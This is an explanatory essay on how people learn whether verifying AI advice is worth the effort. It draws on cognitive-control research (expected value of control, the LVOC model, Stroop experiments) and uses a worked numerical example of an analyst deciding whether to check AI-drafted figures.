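# How People Learn Whether Checking AI Advice Is Worth the Effort

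## The choice between checking and accepting AI advice

People who work with AI systems regularly receive drafts, figures and recommendations, and they either check or accept each one. *Checking* is any effortful attempt to find out whether a piece of AI advice is right before acting on it, and *accepting* is acting on the advice without checking it. Psychologists who study mental effort think people make choices like this by weighing effort against benefit. Some of them hold that people learn the benefit by reinforcement, meaning from the good and bad results that followed the same choice before. Applied to AI advice, that account predicts that people will drift toward accepting. Errors are rare and many are never discovered, so a person's own experience will seldom show that a check was worth the effort, even in work where checking is worth it on average.

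*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) describes a thought experiment in which two analysts each have to produce a page of figures from three companies' filings, a job that takes an hour and a half without help. Both start from the same AI draft. One checks the draft against the filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in thirty-four minutes. The other reads it through, finds it convincing and sends it off after six minutes. The twenty-eight-minute difference is obvious that day, but the two errors left in the second analyst's page are not. Lijo notes that somebody else often bears the consequences of such an error.

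Lijo writes about how to measure the time that AI saves. But suppose the second analyst gets a draft like this every morning. She remembers that today's job was quick and that nobody complained, and tomorrow she has to choose again whether to check the draft or accept it.

A check counts whether or not it succeeds. *Verification Learning Theory* (Trattner, 2026), a model of how people learn to judge claims with an assistant's help, also counts a genuine attempt that ends in the wrong answer as a check, but not a right answer copied from the assistant. There are four cases, because the advice may be right or wrong and the person may check or accept it.

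| Case | What it costs | What the person sees afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Advice right, checked | The effort of the check | The figures match, and the time is gone |
| Advice wrong, checked | The effort of the check, plus the full loss if the check misses the error | Either an error, caught in time, or figures that seem to match |
| Advice right, accepted | Nothing | Nothing; the work moves on |
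| Advice wrong, accepted | The full loss, to the person or to someone else | Nothing at first; later perhaps a complaint, perhaps nothing |

A person who checks AI advice feels the effort every time but sees a benefit only when the check finds an error. Even then, she sees the mistake and not the damage it would have done. If she accepts advice without checking, she sees no difference between good and bad advice unless an error surfaces later. The noticing probability, *u*, is the chance that an error in accepted advice surfaces and she learns of it.

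### Effort and expected payoff

Checking draws on cognitive control, the effortful direction of attention and thought toward a goal, against easier or habitual responses. The classic laboratory example is the Stroop task, in which people see a colour word in ink of another colour, such as GREEN in red, and have to name the ink. People find this harder when the word and ink disagree, because reading the word is automatic and naming the ink takes control. A fluent draft with every figure filled in is a little like the printed word, because it supplies a ready response that the analyst must hold off while she opens the filings. This is only an analogy, and results on colour naming do not by themselves establish anything about briefs.

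Shenhav, Botvinick and Cohen (2013), in *The expected value of control*, proposed that the brain settles how much control to exert by estimating what the control is worth. Their formula for the expected value of control (EVC) is:

EVC(signal, state) = Σ [ Pr(outcome | signal, state) × Value(outcome) ] − Cost(signal)

The expected value of control (EVC) is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability, minus the cost of the effort. The *signal* is a particular piece of control, with an identity (what to do) and an intensity (how hard to do it), so "compare every figure with the filing" and "glance at the odd-looking ones" are different signals. The *state* is the situation, including the difficulty of the task and the person's own motivation. An outcome's value includes its immediate reward or loss and, at a discount, whatever it leads to later. A wrong figure that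 will embarrass the analyst next month therefore counts, provided she foresees it. The cost rises with intensity. The person picks the available signal with the highest EVC, though sometimes no control is worth exerting.

Shenhav and colleagues proposed this as a theory of one brain region, the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, but the cost-benefit idea also has behavioural support and would largely hold even if the anatomy turned out to be wrong. In experiments they review, people avoid tasks that demand control and will give up some reward to do so. Frömer, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Expectations of reward and efficacy guide cognitive control allocation*, found that participants exerted more control when the reward was larger and when getting it depended more on how well they performed, which the paper calls efficacy. Similarly, a person who doubts that she would find an error in AI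 advice has less reason to look for one. Studies on which *Neurocomputational mechanisms underlying the distinct motivational influences of reward and punishment* builds found that people favour speed when good performance is rewarded, and slow down and take more care when poor performance is penalised.

Two recent models apply the same weighing to AI advice. In *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), a person can solve a task with some effort or take the AI's answer with none. Because solving the task takes effort, it may be rational to take the AI's answer even when the person's own would more likely be right. In *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026), a worker chooses how much effort to put into verifying the AI's output. The net benefit of verifying is the AI's error rate, times the chance of detecting an error, times the value of correcting it, minus the effort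 of verifying. Both models describe what a sensible person would do given the payoffs, but they don't explain how people learn what the payoffs are.

### A running example

Some invented numbers make the trade easier to follow. Suppose 2% of the advice is wrong (the error rate, *q* = 0.02). A check finds an error that is present 80% of the time (the detection probability, *d* = 0.8). An error that slips through costs 100 and a check costs 1, in minutes or any other unit. Compared with accepting, a check then gains on average

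q × d × 100 − 1 = 0.02 × 0.8 × 100 − 1 = 0.6 per case.

Calculating the average loss for each option separately gives the same answer. Accepting loses 0.02 × 100 = 2 per case. Checking loses 1 in effort and 0.02 × 0.2 × 100 = 0.4 from missed errors, for a total of 1.4. Over a thousand cases, someone who always checks loses 600 less than someone who never does.

The gain reaches zero when q × 0.8 × 100 = 1, at an error rate of 1.25%. This break-even error rate is the cost of a check divided by the product of the detection probability and the loss. Lijo derives a similar threshold, κ/(c − R), for a checker who also chooses how long to look. Someone who catches only four errors in ten has a break-even rate of 2.5%, so she does better to accept advice that is wrong 2% of the time. If the loss from a missed error is 1,000 instead of 100, the first checker's break-even rate drops to 0.125%, and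 checking is worthwhile even with a very good assistant.

The example assumes that the decision-maker bears the whole loss of 100. Suppose instead that a client bears half of it and she ignores the client's share. A check now saves her 0.8 on average and costs her 1, so she accepts the advice, although she and the client together would be better off if she checked. Huang and colleagues derive a more general result, which does not involve learning: workers who optimise correctly and without bias can verify less than their institution would want.

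### Learning what a check is worth

The analyst does not have these numbers. She has her mornings, and from them she has to form some expectation of what a check will bring. The simplest rule for that kind of learning is:

new value = old value + learning rate × prediction error

The prediction error is the payoff received minus the payoff expected. The learning rate, between 0 and 1, sets how far a single experience moves the expectation. *Rational metareasoning and the plasticity of cognitive control* (Lieder, Shenhav and colleagues, 2018) uses a rule of this form, the Rescorla-Wagner rule, as a simpler rival to its Learned Value of Control (LVOC) model. In the LVOC model, people predict the value of mental effort from features of the situation. The simpler rule is enough to show the difficulty with checking.

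Suppose the analyst starts with the correct expectation, 0.6 per check, and a learning rate of 0.1. She checks a draft and finds nothing wrong. The check's net value is −1, so the prediction error is −1.6 and her expectation falls to 0.44. The next morning she catches a wrong figure. If she credits the check with the 100 she would otherwise have lost, its net value is 99, and her expectation rises to about 10.3.

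But the 100 is a loss that did not happen, so a successful check rewards her only to the extent that she counts the loss it prevented. If she registers only that she spent effort, found a mistake and had to correct it, the check brought −1, like the empty one before it, and her expectation falls again, to about 0.30.

People probably fall somewhere between those two ways of counting. Catching an error is satisfying, and a colleague may say thank you. In the running example, a check finds an error 1.6% of the time, so a catch has to feel worth at least 62.5 times the effort of a check (1 ÷ 0.016) for checking to seem worthwhile. Someone who credits herself with half the avoided loss will conclude from accurate experience that checking is a waste of time.

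The rule is not biased against effort. An analyst who checked every draft, gave checking full credit for every error it caught, and learned slowly enough would stay around 0.6 and keep checking. She would drift toward accepting drafts only under further conditions, most of which concern what she gets to see.

### Following advice and judging it

Measuring such a drift by how often people follow the AI does not show how well they tell good advice from bad, and in this setting the two can be almost completely unrelated. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of experiments on AI-assisted decisions, distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is behaviour. It separates both from *appropriate* reliance, the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect and act accordingly.

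*Beyond AI advice* (2026) describes the distinction using signal detection theory, a standard way of scoring judgments under uncertainty. The hit rate is the share of correct advice that a person follows, and the false-alarm rate is the share of incorrect advice that she follows. A person with good discrimination has a high hit rate and a low false-alarm rate. Response bias, which is separate from discrimination, is her general tendency to accept or reject advice regardless of its quality.

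In the running example, 20 of 1,000 drafts are wrong. A person who accepts everything follows the AI 1,000 times. A person who checks everything catches 16 errors and follows it 984 times, assuming her checks never lead her to reject good advice. A researcher who recorded only how often each person followed the AI would see rates of 100% and 98.4%, and might well conclude that the two people behave alike. But their false-alarm rates, meaning the share of wrong drafts each accepts, are 100% and 20%. A third person who rejected 16 drafts at random would also follow the AI 984 times, but would still accept nearly every wrong draft.

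Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) make a related distinction in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. They define the reliance level as the probability that a person chooses the AI's recommendation when it differs from her own. They then divide the payoff she loses, compared with an ideal decision-maker, into the loss from following the AI too much or too little overall and the loss from following it in the wrong cases. The reliance level is awkward to apply to the analyst with a finished draft in front of her, because it requires her to have already reached her own judgment, and she usually has not.

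Leaning toward accepting AI advice improves results when the AI is more accurate than the person, according to *Beyond AI advice*, so frequent acceptance is not in itself a fault. People can also tell good advice from bad without checking, because some errors are obvious. Evidence of checking therefore has to come from the effort itself, such as whether the analyst opened the filings and how long she spent on them.

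### The argument, premise by premise

The case for expecting a decline in checking runs as follows.

1. People weigh the effort of a check against the payoff they expect from it.
2. They learn that payoff from experience.
3. Errors in the advice are rare, so most checks find nothing.
4. Errors that slip through often go unnoticed, so accepting seldom appears to cost anything.
5. Nothing else keeps checking up.
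6. Checking therefore declines with experience, even where it pays on average.

The support for the first two premises comes mostly from tasks without AI. Frömer and colleagues tested in the laboratory how people weigh effort, and Lieder and colleagues compared their learning model with five experiments on visual attention and Stroop-like tasks. Extending either result to an analyst and her filings is an inference, perhaps a reasonable one, but checking a brief takes many minutes and naming a colour takes about a second. The same decline in checking could also occur without people learning anything about the benefit of effort. In Trattner's model, people revise their *perceived reliability*, the share of the assistant's advice that they believe to be right, and check less as it rises.

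How often AI advice is wrong depends heavily on the task. Lijo had an AI model draft 140 briefs of the kind in the thought experiment and found no errors except those he had planted. If the briefs are treated as 140 independent trials, the error rate is below 2.1% with 95% confidence, though Lijo calls that treatment generous because the briefs came from only 20 sets of filings. Lijo also re-analyses a consulting study in which the researchers deliberately picked a task that GPT-4 handled badly. Consultants working without AI got it right 84.5% of the time, compared with 71% for those who used GPT-4 and 60% for those who used GPT-4 after seeing an overview of prompting. A person who checked the AI's advice on a task like that would soon find an error.

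In the running example, checking is not worth the effort when the error rate is below 1.25%, so an analyst who learns to stop checking is right to do so. The argument describes a mistake only when the error rate is above that break-even point but still low enough that most checks find nothing. This range extends to lower error rates when a missed error does more harm.

Premise 4 depends on the noticing probability, which differs a great deal between offices. A wrong figure may bring an angry call the same afternoon, sit in a client's spreadsheet for years, or be corrected by a colleague who never mentions it. If analysts promptly learned of every escaped error, they would see over the long run that accepting leads to an average loss of 2 per case, and experience would count in favour of checking.

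The fifth premise is the easiest to make false, because employers can do so deliberately by requiring a signed comparison with the source or auditing a sample of briefs. Some tasks also make it false by their nature. Trattner distinguishes tasks that people can complete by copying a correct verdict from tasks that they can answer correctly only by checking, such as saying which change in the evidence would alter the verdict. An analyst who seriously tries to answer the second kind has to check, however little she expects to gain from it.

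## How people learn what mental effort is worth

The argument that people come to check AI advice less begins with two claims about people in general. They weigh effort against the payoff they expect, and they learn from experience what payoff to expect. Psychologists can test the first claim by announcing the payoff before each trial and measuring how hard people work. To test the second, they have to leave the payoff unannounced so that people can learn it only by doing the task. Nearly all these experiments use tasks that take a second or two, and none of those described below involves an AI system.

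### Weighing effort against an announced payoff

Frömer and colleagues used a picture before each Stroop trial to tell participants whether they could win $0.10 or $1.00, and whether winning it would depend on their performance. On high-efficacy trials, a fast and correct answer always earned the money. On low-efficacy trials, a weighted coin flip decided whether participants won, as long as they pressed a key.

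In such a design, people might win less often when chance decides the outcome. They would then have two reasons to try less, because they would expect a smaller reward and their effort would make no difference. The researchers therefore matched the odds of the coin flip to each person's success rate over their last ten high-efficacy trials. Participants won about equally often either way, so the conditions differed only in whether effort helped.

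In the first study, with 21 participants, correct answers came about 10 milliseconds sooner for the larger reward and about 15 milliseconds sooner when performance counted. In the second, with 44 participants, the differences were about 5 and 6 milliseconds. A third study, with 35 participants and four levels each of reward and efficacy, showed the same pattern. People did not become less accurate as they sped up, so they were not just rushing. In the two larger studies, the bigger reward also made more difference when performance counted, as expected if people combine the size of a reward with their chance of earning it by trying. The first study showed a similar difference, but with so few participants it could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.116).

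Brain recordings from the second study fit this account. An early response to the picture grew with reward and with efficacy separately, while a later response, just before the coloured word appeared, reflected the two combined.

These effects are small. A typical correct answer in the second study took about 650 milliseconds, so each incentive changed the speed by roughly 1%. Participants kept working fairly hard even when their effort could earn them nothing. Frömer and colleagues suggest that people may dislike making errors, may find it tiring to keep adjusting their effort, or may have learned over a lifetime that trying usually helps. If the combined effect of reward and efficacy holds for AI advice, telling an analyst how serious an error would be will do little to make her check harder if she doubts she could find one.

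In *Dissociable influences of reward and punishment on adaptive cognitive control*, Leng, Yee and colleagues (2021) compared how rewards and penalties affect speed and caution. The 32 participants completed as many Stroop trials as they liked in intervals of 8 to 12 seconds, earning 1 or 10 cents for each correct answer and losing 1 or 10 cents for each wrong one. People answered faster and no less accurately when rewards were larger, but larger penalties made them so careful that they gave fewer correct answers per second.

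Leng and colleagues treat each answer as a build-up of evidence towards a threshold, and suppose that people try to maximise

(R × (1 − ER) − P × ER) / response time − E × v²

R is the reward for a correct answer, P is the penalty for a wrong one, and ER is the error rate. The speed at which evidence builds up is v, and E sets how effortful it is to raise that speed by concentrating harder. The best response to a larger R is mainly to concentrate harder, while the best response to a larger P is to raise the threshold and wait for more evidence before answering. The participants' speed and accuracy fitted both predictions. Checking a draft before sending it looks more like waiting for evidence than like concentrating harder, so an analyst's checking may depend more on the penalty for a wrong page than on the reward for a good one. This is an inference, since the participants named colours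 and did not check drafts.

Researchers agree less about what counts as the cost. In one experiment in *The role of objective and subjective effort costs in voluntary task choice*, participants switched to a harder task less often the more time it took, and their ratings of how effortful it was did not improve predictions of their choices. Marcowski, Bialaszek and Winkielman (2025) propose that effort also has benefits, and that the balance varies between people and situations. Some analysts, for example, may enjoy hunting for errors. Kukkonen and colleagues (2025) question the assumption that people freely adjust their effort to suit the reward, and investigate whether adjusting it has a cost of its own. If it does, an analyst may check every draft or none because deciding each morning is too much trouble.

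### How the LVOC model works

Calculating the expected value of control for every kind and amount of effort would take time. A person who is about to read a word aloud instead of naming its ink color has only a fraction of a second to stop herself. Lieder and colleagues propose in their Learned Value of Control (LVOC) model that people use an estimate built up from earlier experience instead of doing the calculation on the spot.

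The estimate rests on *features*, which are facts about the situation such as "the ink is red" or "the word is GREEN". Each feature is either present (1) or absent (0). For a single control signal with intensity *c*, the predicted value is

w₀ + Σ wₖ fₖ + a·c + Σ bₖ fₖ·c − cost(c) − w_T·T

The first two terms represent how good the situation is regardless of the person's effort, so they do not affect her choice. The weight *a* is the general value of effort. Each *bₖ* is the extra value of effort when feature *k* is present, and most of the interesting learning involves these weights. The cost of control rises with its intensity, and the last term is a penalty for response time, T.

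Take a Stroop task that pays for correct answers in red ink and in no other colour. Suppose a participant has come to put the general value of full effort at 1 and the extra value for red ink at 5, and that full effort costs 2. Leaving time aside, full effort is worth 1 + 5 − 2 = 4 when the ink is red and 1 − 2 = −1 when it is blue. She concentrates on the red words and coasts through the blue ones. (The numbers are invented.)

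She gets such weights from experience. The simple learning rule in the running example moves a single expectation by a fixed fraction of the prediction error. In the LVOC model a person instead holds a range of plausible values for every weight, with a probability for each, and revises the whole range by Bayes' rule:

P(weights | all experience so far) ∝ P(weights | earlier experience) × P(latest experience | weights)

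An experience consists of the situation, the effort exerted, the reward, the response time and the situation that followed. When one decision leads to one reward, learning from these experiences amounts to Bayesian linear regression, a standard way of fitting a weighted sum of features to data. Early experiences change the weights a lot and later ones change them less, because the range of plausible values narrows. When two features always appear together, the learner cannot tell which one matters and divides the credit between them.

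In all of Lieder and colleagues' simulations, chance plays a part in how hard the simulated person tries. She draws two sets of weights at random from her current range, averages them and picks the effort with the highest predicted value. While she is still unsure what effort is worth, she sometimes tries hard even though her best guess is that it isn't worthwhile, which gives her a chance to discover that she was wrong. This happens less often as she grows more certain. In the Stroop and flanker simulations, her effort also starts at its level from the previous trial and moves gradually towards the new best level, so it might not move far under time pressure.

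Lieder and colleagues mainly claim that people learn to predict the value of effort from features of the situation and then choose, with some randomness, the effort that looks best. They do not insist on the exact mechanism described above.

### Fitting the model to five experiments

Lieder and colleagues compared the model with five experiments that other researchers had already published.

| Task | What the experimenters arranged | What participants did |
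|---|---|---|
| Find the T among three L's, each in a coloured circle | During training the T always appeared in the green circle | Found it faster with practice, then slowed down when it appeared in other circles |
| Stroop task with pay | Correct answers earned money for two of the four ink colours | Named the paid colours faster and with fewer errors |
| Flanker task: name the colour of a square between two others | A random quarter of trials carried a reward for a correct answer | Answered easy trials, on which all three squares match, faster after a rewarded easy trial than after a rewarded hard one |
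| Stroop task without pay | Some words usually disagreed with their ink | Handled the disagreement better with those words |
| Name the animal in a picture with an animal's name printed over it | For some kinds of animal the printed name was usually wrong | Handled wrong names better on new pictures of those animals |

The researchers compared the LVOC model with two simpler ones. The Rescorla-Wagner rule links each stimulus directly to a control signal and strengthens the link after a reward. Win-stay lose-shift repeats whatever worked last time and otherwise switches at random. They scored the fits to the visual search and paid Stroop data with the Bayesian Information Criterion, which penalizes extra parameters and gives better models lower scores. For visual search, the LVOC model scored 1,818, compared with 3,450 for win-stay lose-shift and 9,763 for Rescorla-Wagner. For the paid Stroop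 task, the scores in the same order were 45, 2,455 and 1,334. The LVOC model also fitted the flanker task best, but it predicted a difference of 7 milliseconds, while people had shown a difference of 27.

These margins are large, but the comparison was slightly uneven. In the Stroop and flanker tasks, both simpler models treated control as all or nothing, while the LVOC model let it vary continuously, so part of its advantage there may come from that difference and not from its account of how people learn. Lieder and colleagues also fitted several parameters separately to each Stroop and flanker experiment. One was the monetary value of the satisfaction of answering correctly. Nobody measured this value, and the fitted estimates varied widely, from 1.6 cents in one experiment to 18 cents in another. The visual search result is more impressive because the researchers fitted no free parameters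 to those data, though they took two timing constants from the original report.

The unpaid experiments give more direct support for learning by features. In the animal-picture experiment, people responded to new pictures as if they had learned something about cats or fish in general. A model that stored a separate lesson for each picture could not explain this. In the unpaid Stroop task, the experimenters added a second clue, the font, which gave the same information as the first. To their surprise, it did not help people learn. The LVOC model predicts this because two clues that always agree share the credit.

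When the T stopped favouring the green circle, people dropped their old habit faster than the model's simulations did. Lieder and colleagues suggest adding a mechanism to the model that discounts old lessons, or speeds up learning, once a person detects a change. People with clear feedback may therefore abandon an outdated lesson sooner than the basic model predicts.

### Effort in the wrong place

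A learner who relies on features can immediately apply an old lesson to a new situation, because the two usually share some features. This is mostly useful, but it can also go wrong. Bustamante, Lieder and colleagues (2021) designed an experiment in which it should go wrong, described in *Learning to Overexert Cognitive Control in a Stroop Task*.

The 30 participants saw colour words in ink of a different colour and chose on every trial whether to name the ink, which takes effort, or read the word, which is nearly automatic. Only one choice earned points on each trial. The ink colour or the word always indicated which, but participants had to learn the pattern by trial and error. In 320 training trials, they might learn, for example, that naming the ink earned points when the ink was blue and, separately, when the word was RED, but they never saw the word RED in blue ink.

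Participants then saw the two features together during another 200 trials, and for that combination they were rewarded for reading the word. Suppose a participant has learned that blue ink adds 3 to the value of naming the ink, that the word RED also adds 3, and that the effort subtracts 1. With one feature present, naming the ink is worth 2. With both present, she adds the values and estimates 3 + 3 − 1 = 5, so she tries hardest on the trials where naming the ink earns her nothing.

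People made this mistake, naming the ink more often on these combined trials than on comparison trials, where reading the word also paid but neither feature had favoured either task in training. The researchers also varied how often participants continued to see only one of the two features, in trials where naming the ink still paid. These trials made up 0%, 20% or 50% of the second phase for three groups of ten people. Groups with more of them named the ink more often on the combined trials and earned fewer points per minute. This happened even though naming the ink paid on exactly half of all second-phase trials in every group.

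All three groups improved over the 40 combined trials but were still making the mistake at the end. They probably improved because people gradually began to treat "RED in blue ink" as its own feature. Participants had a small financial incentive of one dollar for every 200 points, and the researchers doubled the points in the second phase to keep them interested.

Boredom or laziness does not explain why participants named too many inks, because people normally prefer the easier task, which was reading the words. Bustamante and colleagues also fitted a rival model in which people simply link colours and words to particular keys, and it did much worse (3,309 against 1,064 on the same criterion). Still, the experiment does not fully separate learning that effort is rewarded from learning that the ink-naming task is rewarded. A participant who had learned "blue ink means do the ink-naming task",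 without thinking about effort, would have made the same mistake.

The model did not predict one result. The groups that saw more single-feature trials also named the ink too often on the comparison trials, which were part of the same experiment but shared no colours or words with the single-feature trials. Bustamante and colleagues could reproduce this by letting the general value of effort, the weight *a* above, change faster than the weights for particular features. They chose that adjustment after seeing the data, so it is only a possible explanation. They acknowledge that the experiment, which had ten people in each group, should be repeated on a larger scale.

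Evidence of the opposite mistake, trying too little because of an old lesson, is weaker and comes from the paid Stroop task in the table. If green was one of the paid ink colours, people did worse when the word GREEN appeared in another ink, although the word never predicted pay. Simulations with the LVOC model suggest this happened because people could earn the money without effort when GREEN appeared in green ink, since reading the word gave the right answer. They would then have learned that effort was worth less when they saw GREEN, and applied that lesson to trials where they needed the effort. But Bustamante and colleagues point out that a general preference for easy tasks could produce the same result.

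### Learning where extra effort helps

Even when a reward is large, extra effort can be pointless if it hardly improves performance. Economists would call the improvement in payoff from a little more effort its marginal value. In *Is the juice worth the squeeze*, Otto, Braem and colleagues (2022) asked whether people learn this marginal value separately for different settings.

In Otto and colleagues' first experiment, participants switched between tasks, which slows people down each time the task changes. The settings differed in how often the task changed. At first, the offer of a reward reduced the slowing in every setting. Over time, participants learned to put in the extra effort only where it made a comparatively large difference. The researchers found a similar effect in their second experiment, which used a flanker task with settings that differed in how often the surrounding items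 conflicted with the target.

This supports the second premise, since people started by making an effort everywhere and cut back with experience. It also shows that cutting back can be sensible, as it is for an analyst whose assistant is accurate enough.

In *When models matter*, Held, Lesage and colleagues (2025) studied a choice between two ways of deciding, which is a little closer to the choice between checking AI advice and accepting it. A person can repeat whatever brought a reward before, which takes little thought, or plan by working out which action leads to which result. Psychologists call these *model-free* and *model-based* control.

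In the task, a space travel game, participants saw one of two pairs of spaceships on each trial and picked a ship. In each pair, one ship always flew to a red planet and the other to a purple one, where an alien gave them 0 to 9 points. The number of points each alien gave changed slowly over time. A participant who had just done well on the red planet could pick the same ship again if she saw the same pair. If she saw the other pair, she had to plan, by remembering which of its ships flew to the red planet.

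For the first 125 trials, one group of students got the same pair as on the previous trial 80% of the time. The other group got a different pair from the previous trial 80% of the time, which made planning more useful to them. Nobody told either group how often the pairs would change. For the next 125 trials, the pairs repeated and alternated equally often for both groups. Held and colleagues estimated how much each of the 140 participants relied on planning in this second phase, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.79 for the group that had seen frequent changes and 0.67 for the other. The difference is modest (Cohen's d = 0.4) and most likely came from their experience in the first phase, since both groups played the same game in the second.

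There are reasons to be cautious about this estimate, which comes from fitting a computational model to people's choices. The researchers did not find the same difference with a simpler regression on how often people returned to a planet after a good or bad result. The students also had little to gain from planning. They earned course credit and no bonus for points, and the correlation between planning and points was only 0.17 when the researchers simulated the condition with frequent changes. The group with frequent repetitions may simply have formed stronger habits. Its members did stick more to the same spaceships regardless of reward, and Held and colleagues say that frequent changes may have kept habits from forming in the other group.

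They also remark that, in their laboratory's earlier work, people learned such settings slowly and perhaps had trouble unlearning them. That seems inconsistent with the quick unlearning in the visual search task. The two tasks differ in many ways, but one plausible reason is that a person looking for a letter can see immediately that it is not where she expected, while a person who plans too little in the space game only earns somewhat fewer points.

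### From easy questions to hard ones

No published experiment appears to have fitted the LVOC model to people who check AI advice, so the following account of the analyst and her drafts is an inference from the laboratory tasks.

According to Lieder and colleagues, people should become less inclined to make an effort when the effortful option turns out worse than they expected, or when the automatic option turns out better. An analyst can have both experiences with the same AI assistant. She might check one draft and find no errors, then send the next one unread because she is in a hurry, and nothing bad happens.

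Now suppose she starts with easy briefs on large companies with tidy accounts, where the assistant is wrong 0.5% of the time. As before, a check takes effort valued at 1 and catches 80% of errors, and a missed error is a loss of 100. Even if she gives a check full credit for the loss it prevents, a check on an easy brief is worth 0.005 × 0.8 × 100 − 1 = −0.6. With enough experience she learns this and rightly stops checking.

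Then her employer gives her hard briefs on companies that have restated their accounts. The same assistant is wrong on 5% of these, so a check is now worth 0.05 × 0.8 × 100 − 1 = 3. But the features she has learned from, which are the assistant, the layout and the confident prose, haven't changed. If she has no weight yet for "restated accounts", her estimate is still −0.6 and she accepts the draft without checking it.

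If she notices that these companies are different and checks many of their drafts, she can learn a weight of 3.6 for the new feature, raising her estimate from −0.6 to the correct 3. The LVOC model allows for this, and Otto and colleagues found that people made roughly this kind of distinction. She needs a feature that separates the hard briefs from the easy ones, and she needs to check enough of the hard ones to learn from them. An AI draft may not supply the feature, because a draft full of errors can look as finished as a correct one, and her old estimate makes her less likely to check.

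Mixing the briefs from the start might not help. If nine in ten are easy and she does not distinguish them from the hard ones, her average check is worth 0.9 × (−0.6) + 0.1 × 3 = −0.24, so she learns to accept them all without checking. Over a thousand briefs, she gains 300 less than if she had checked only the hundred hard ones.

If Bustamante and colleagues are right that people learn a general value of effort faster than a specific one, the risk is greater, because she would conclude that checking this assistant is a waste of time before she had learned that checking it on simple revenue figures is a waste of time. Conversely, someone who learned to check while using a poor assistant may keep checking a much better one. The laboratory evidence is better for that kind of mistake, since Bustamante and colleagues observed people trying too hard.

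An experiment could test the idea directly by having one group practise on easy questions and another on hard ones, then giving both the same mixed set, as in the space game. If the first group opened the sources less often on the hard questions than the second group did, even after the researchers accounted for how reliable each group believed the assistant to be, that would support learned value.

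### Seconds of effort and instant results

In the laboratory, people usually found out quickly how they had done. Bustamante and colleagues gave participants three seconds to respond, then showed them the result for one second, including how many points they had missed if they chose wrong. In the space game, participants had a second and a half to pick a ship and received their points moments later. But when the analyst accepts a wrong draft, she isn't shown what a check would have saved.

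An analyst also gets far fewer chances to learn than participants in an experiment. Bustamante and colleagues fitted 520 trials into about an hour. At one draft every working day, she would need two years to check that many, and the assistant would probably change in that time.

Even with quick feedback, people learn more slowly when results are erratic. In *Environmental uncertainty shapes human effort learning*, an experiment on physical force, participants had to discover how much force a task needed. They revised their expectations more slowly between trials when the required force was noisy or liable to change. The results of checking AI advice are even noisier, because a check may or may not find an error.

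Learning is also harder when results are delayed. In the LVOC model, when the result of an effort comes late, the person learns from their own prediction of it instead. An analyst who already believes that accepted drafts cause no trouble would then be learning partly from her own belief. If no result ever comes, the model needs an extra assumption. In their flanker simulation, Lieder and colleagues assumed that people learn nothing from trials without feedback. An analyst who accepts a draft and hears no more about it might likewise learn nothing and keep the same estimate. Or she might take the silence as a good result and become a little more willing to accept the next draft.

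The length of a check may also matter because people have time to reason before a long one. Lieder and colleagues introduced learned estimates because people often have no time to work out what effort is worth. An analyst with half an hour of checking ahead of her can remind herself that this client reads the footnotes, or that the assistant struggled with a similar company last year, and decide to check regardless of what her past mornings have taught her. Bustamante and colleagues accept that people may work out the value of effort in this way as well as learning it. But Lieder and colleagues cite work in which the same kind of learning accounts for aspects of how people learn to plan and to choose between strategies, so it may not be confined to split-second decisions. We cannot tell from colour naming how much of an analyst's choice comes from habit and how much from this sort of reasoning.

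## Rare errors make most checks look wasted

In the running example, a check finds an error 1.6% of the time. An analyst who checks one draft every working day makes about 20 checks in a month. The chance that none of them finds an error is 0.984²⁰, or 72%, even though a check is worth 0.6 on average.

Whether an empty month changes the analyst's mind depends on how quickly she learns. Suppose she gives herself full credit for every loss she prevents, so that her way of counting is not the problem. She starts with a generous estimate of +1 per check and has a learning rate of 0.1. An empty check brings −1, so after *n* empty checks in a row her estimate is

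−1 + 2 × 0.9ⁿ

After six empty checks the estimate is 0.06, so checking still looks slightly better than accepting. After the seventh it is −0.04, and accepting looks better. The chance that the first seven checks are all empty is 0.984⁷, or 89%. Less than two weeks into the job, most analysts of this kind would conclude that checking is a waste of time, even though they remembered every result correctly.

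Catching an error early would help only briefly. If her first check finds one, her estimate jumps from 1 to 10.8. The estimate then falls below zero after 24 empty checks, and there is a 68% chance that the next 24 checks are all empty.

### A better assistant means a longer wait

The average wait to catch an error is 1/(q × d) checks. In the running example that is 62.5 checks, or about three months at one draft a day. If the error rate halves to 1% and nothing else changes, the wait doubles. This does no harm, because 1% is below the break-even rate and the analyst is right to stop checking.

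The longer wait becomes a problem if people give a better assistant more important work, where a missed error does more damage. In the table below, the loss from a missed error is inversely proportional to the error rate, so a check is worth 0.6 on average in every row.

| Error rate | Loss from a missed error | Average wait for a catch | No catch in 7 checks | No catch in 20 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
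| 2% | 100 | 62.5 checks (about 3 months) | 89% | 72% |
| 1% | 200 | 125 checks (about 6 months) | 95% | 85% |
| 0.2% | 1,000 | 625 checks (about 2½ years) | 99% | 97% |

A larger loss also makes each catch more rewarding, but for this learner that hardly makes up for the longer wait. If she catches an error worth 1,000 on her first check, she decides checking isn't worth the effort at the 44th empty check after it, compared with the 24th for an error worth 100. The reward is ten times as large and the average wait is ten times as long, but she tolerates fewer than twice as many empty checks.

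These figures depend heavily on the learning rate. With a rate of 0.01 instead of 0.1, she needs 69 empty checks to turn against checking, and only a third of analysts would have that many before their first catch. In the LVOC model, too, learning slows as experience accumulates, so someone who had already checked hundreds of drafts would barely react to seven empty ones. The third premise therefore holds only if errors are rare and people judge by a fairly short stretch of their experience. Psychologists have tested whether people do this.

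### Choosing as if rare events won't happen

Barron and Erev (2003), in *Small feedback-based decisions and their limited correspondence to description-based decisions*, asked people to choose repeatedly between two unmarked buttons, with no information except the results of their own choices. In one version, one button always took away 3 points, while the other took away 32 points one time in ten and nothing otherwise. The first button resembles checking, which brings a small certain loss, and the second resembles accepting, which brings a rare large one. The second button was slightly worse, with an average loss of 3.2 points per press, but people pressed it on 60% of 400 trials, which would mean losing 32 points about 24 times.

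Psychologists call this *underweighting of rare events*, which means that after experience, people choose as if rare outcomes were less likely than they are. The term describes how people choose, not what they believe. In *On the description-experience gap, and human reaction to dynamic systems*, Erev reviews research in which people who read a description of the odds are at first too sensitive to rare outcomes. Feedback then reverses this bias, and most people behave as if they believe "it won't happen to me."

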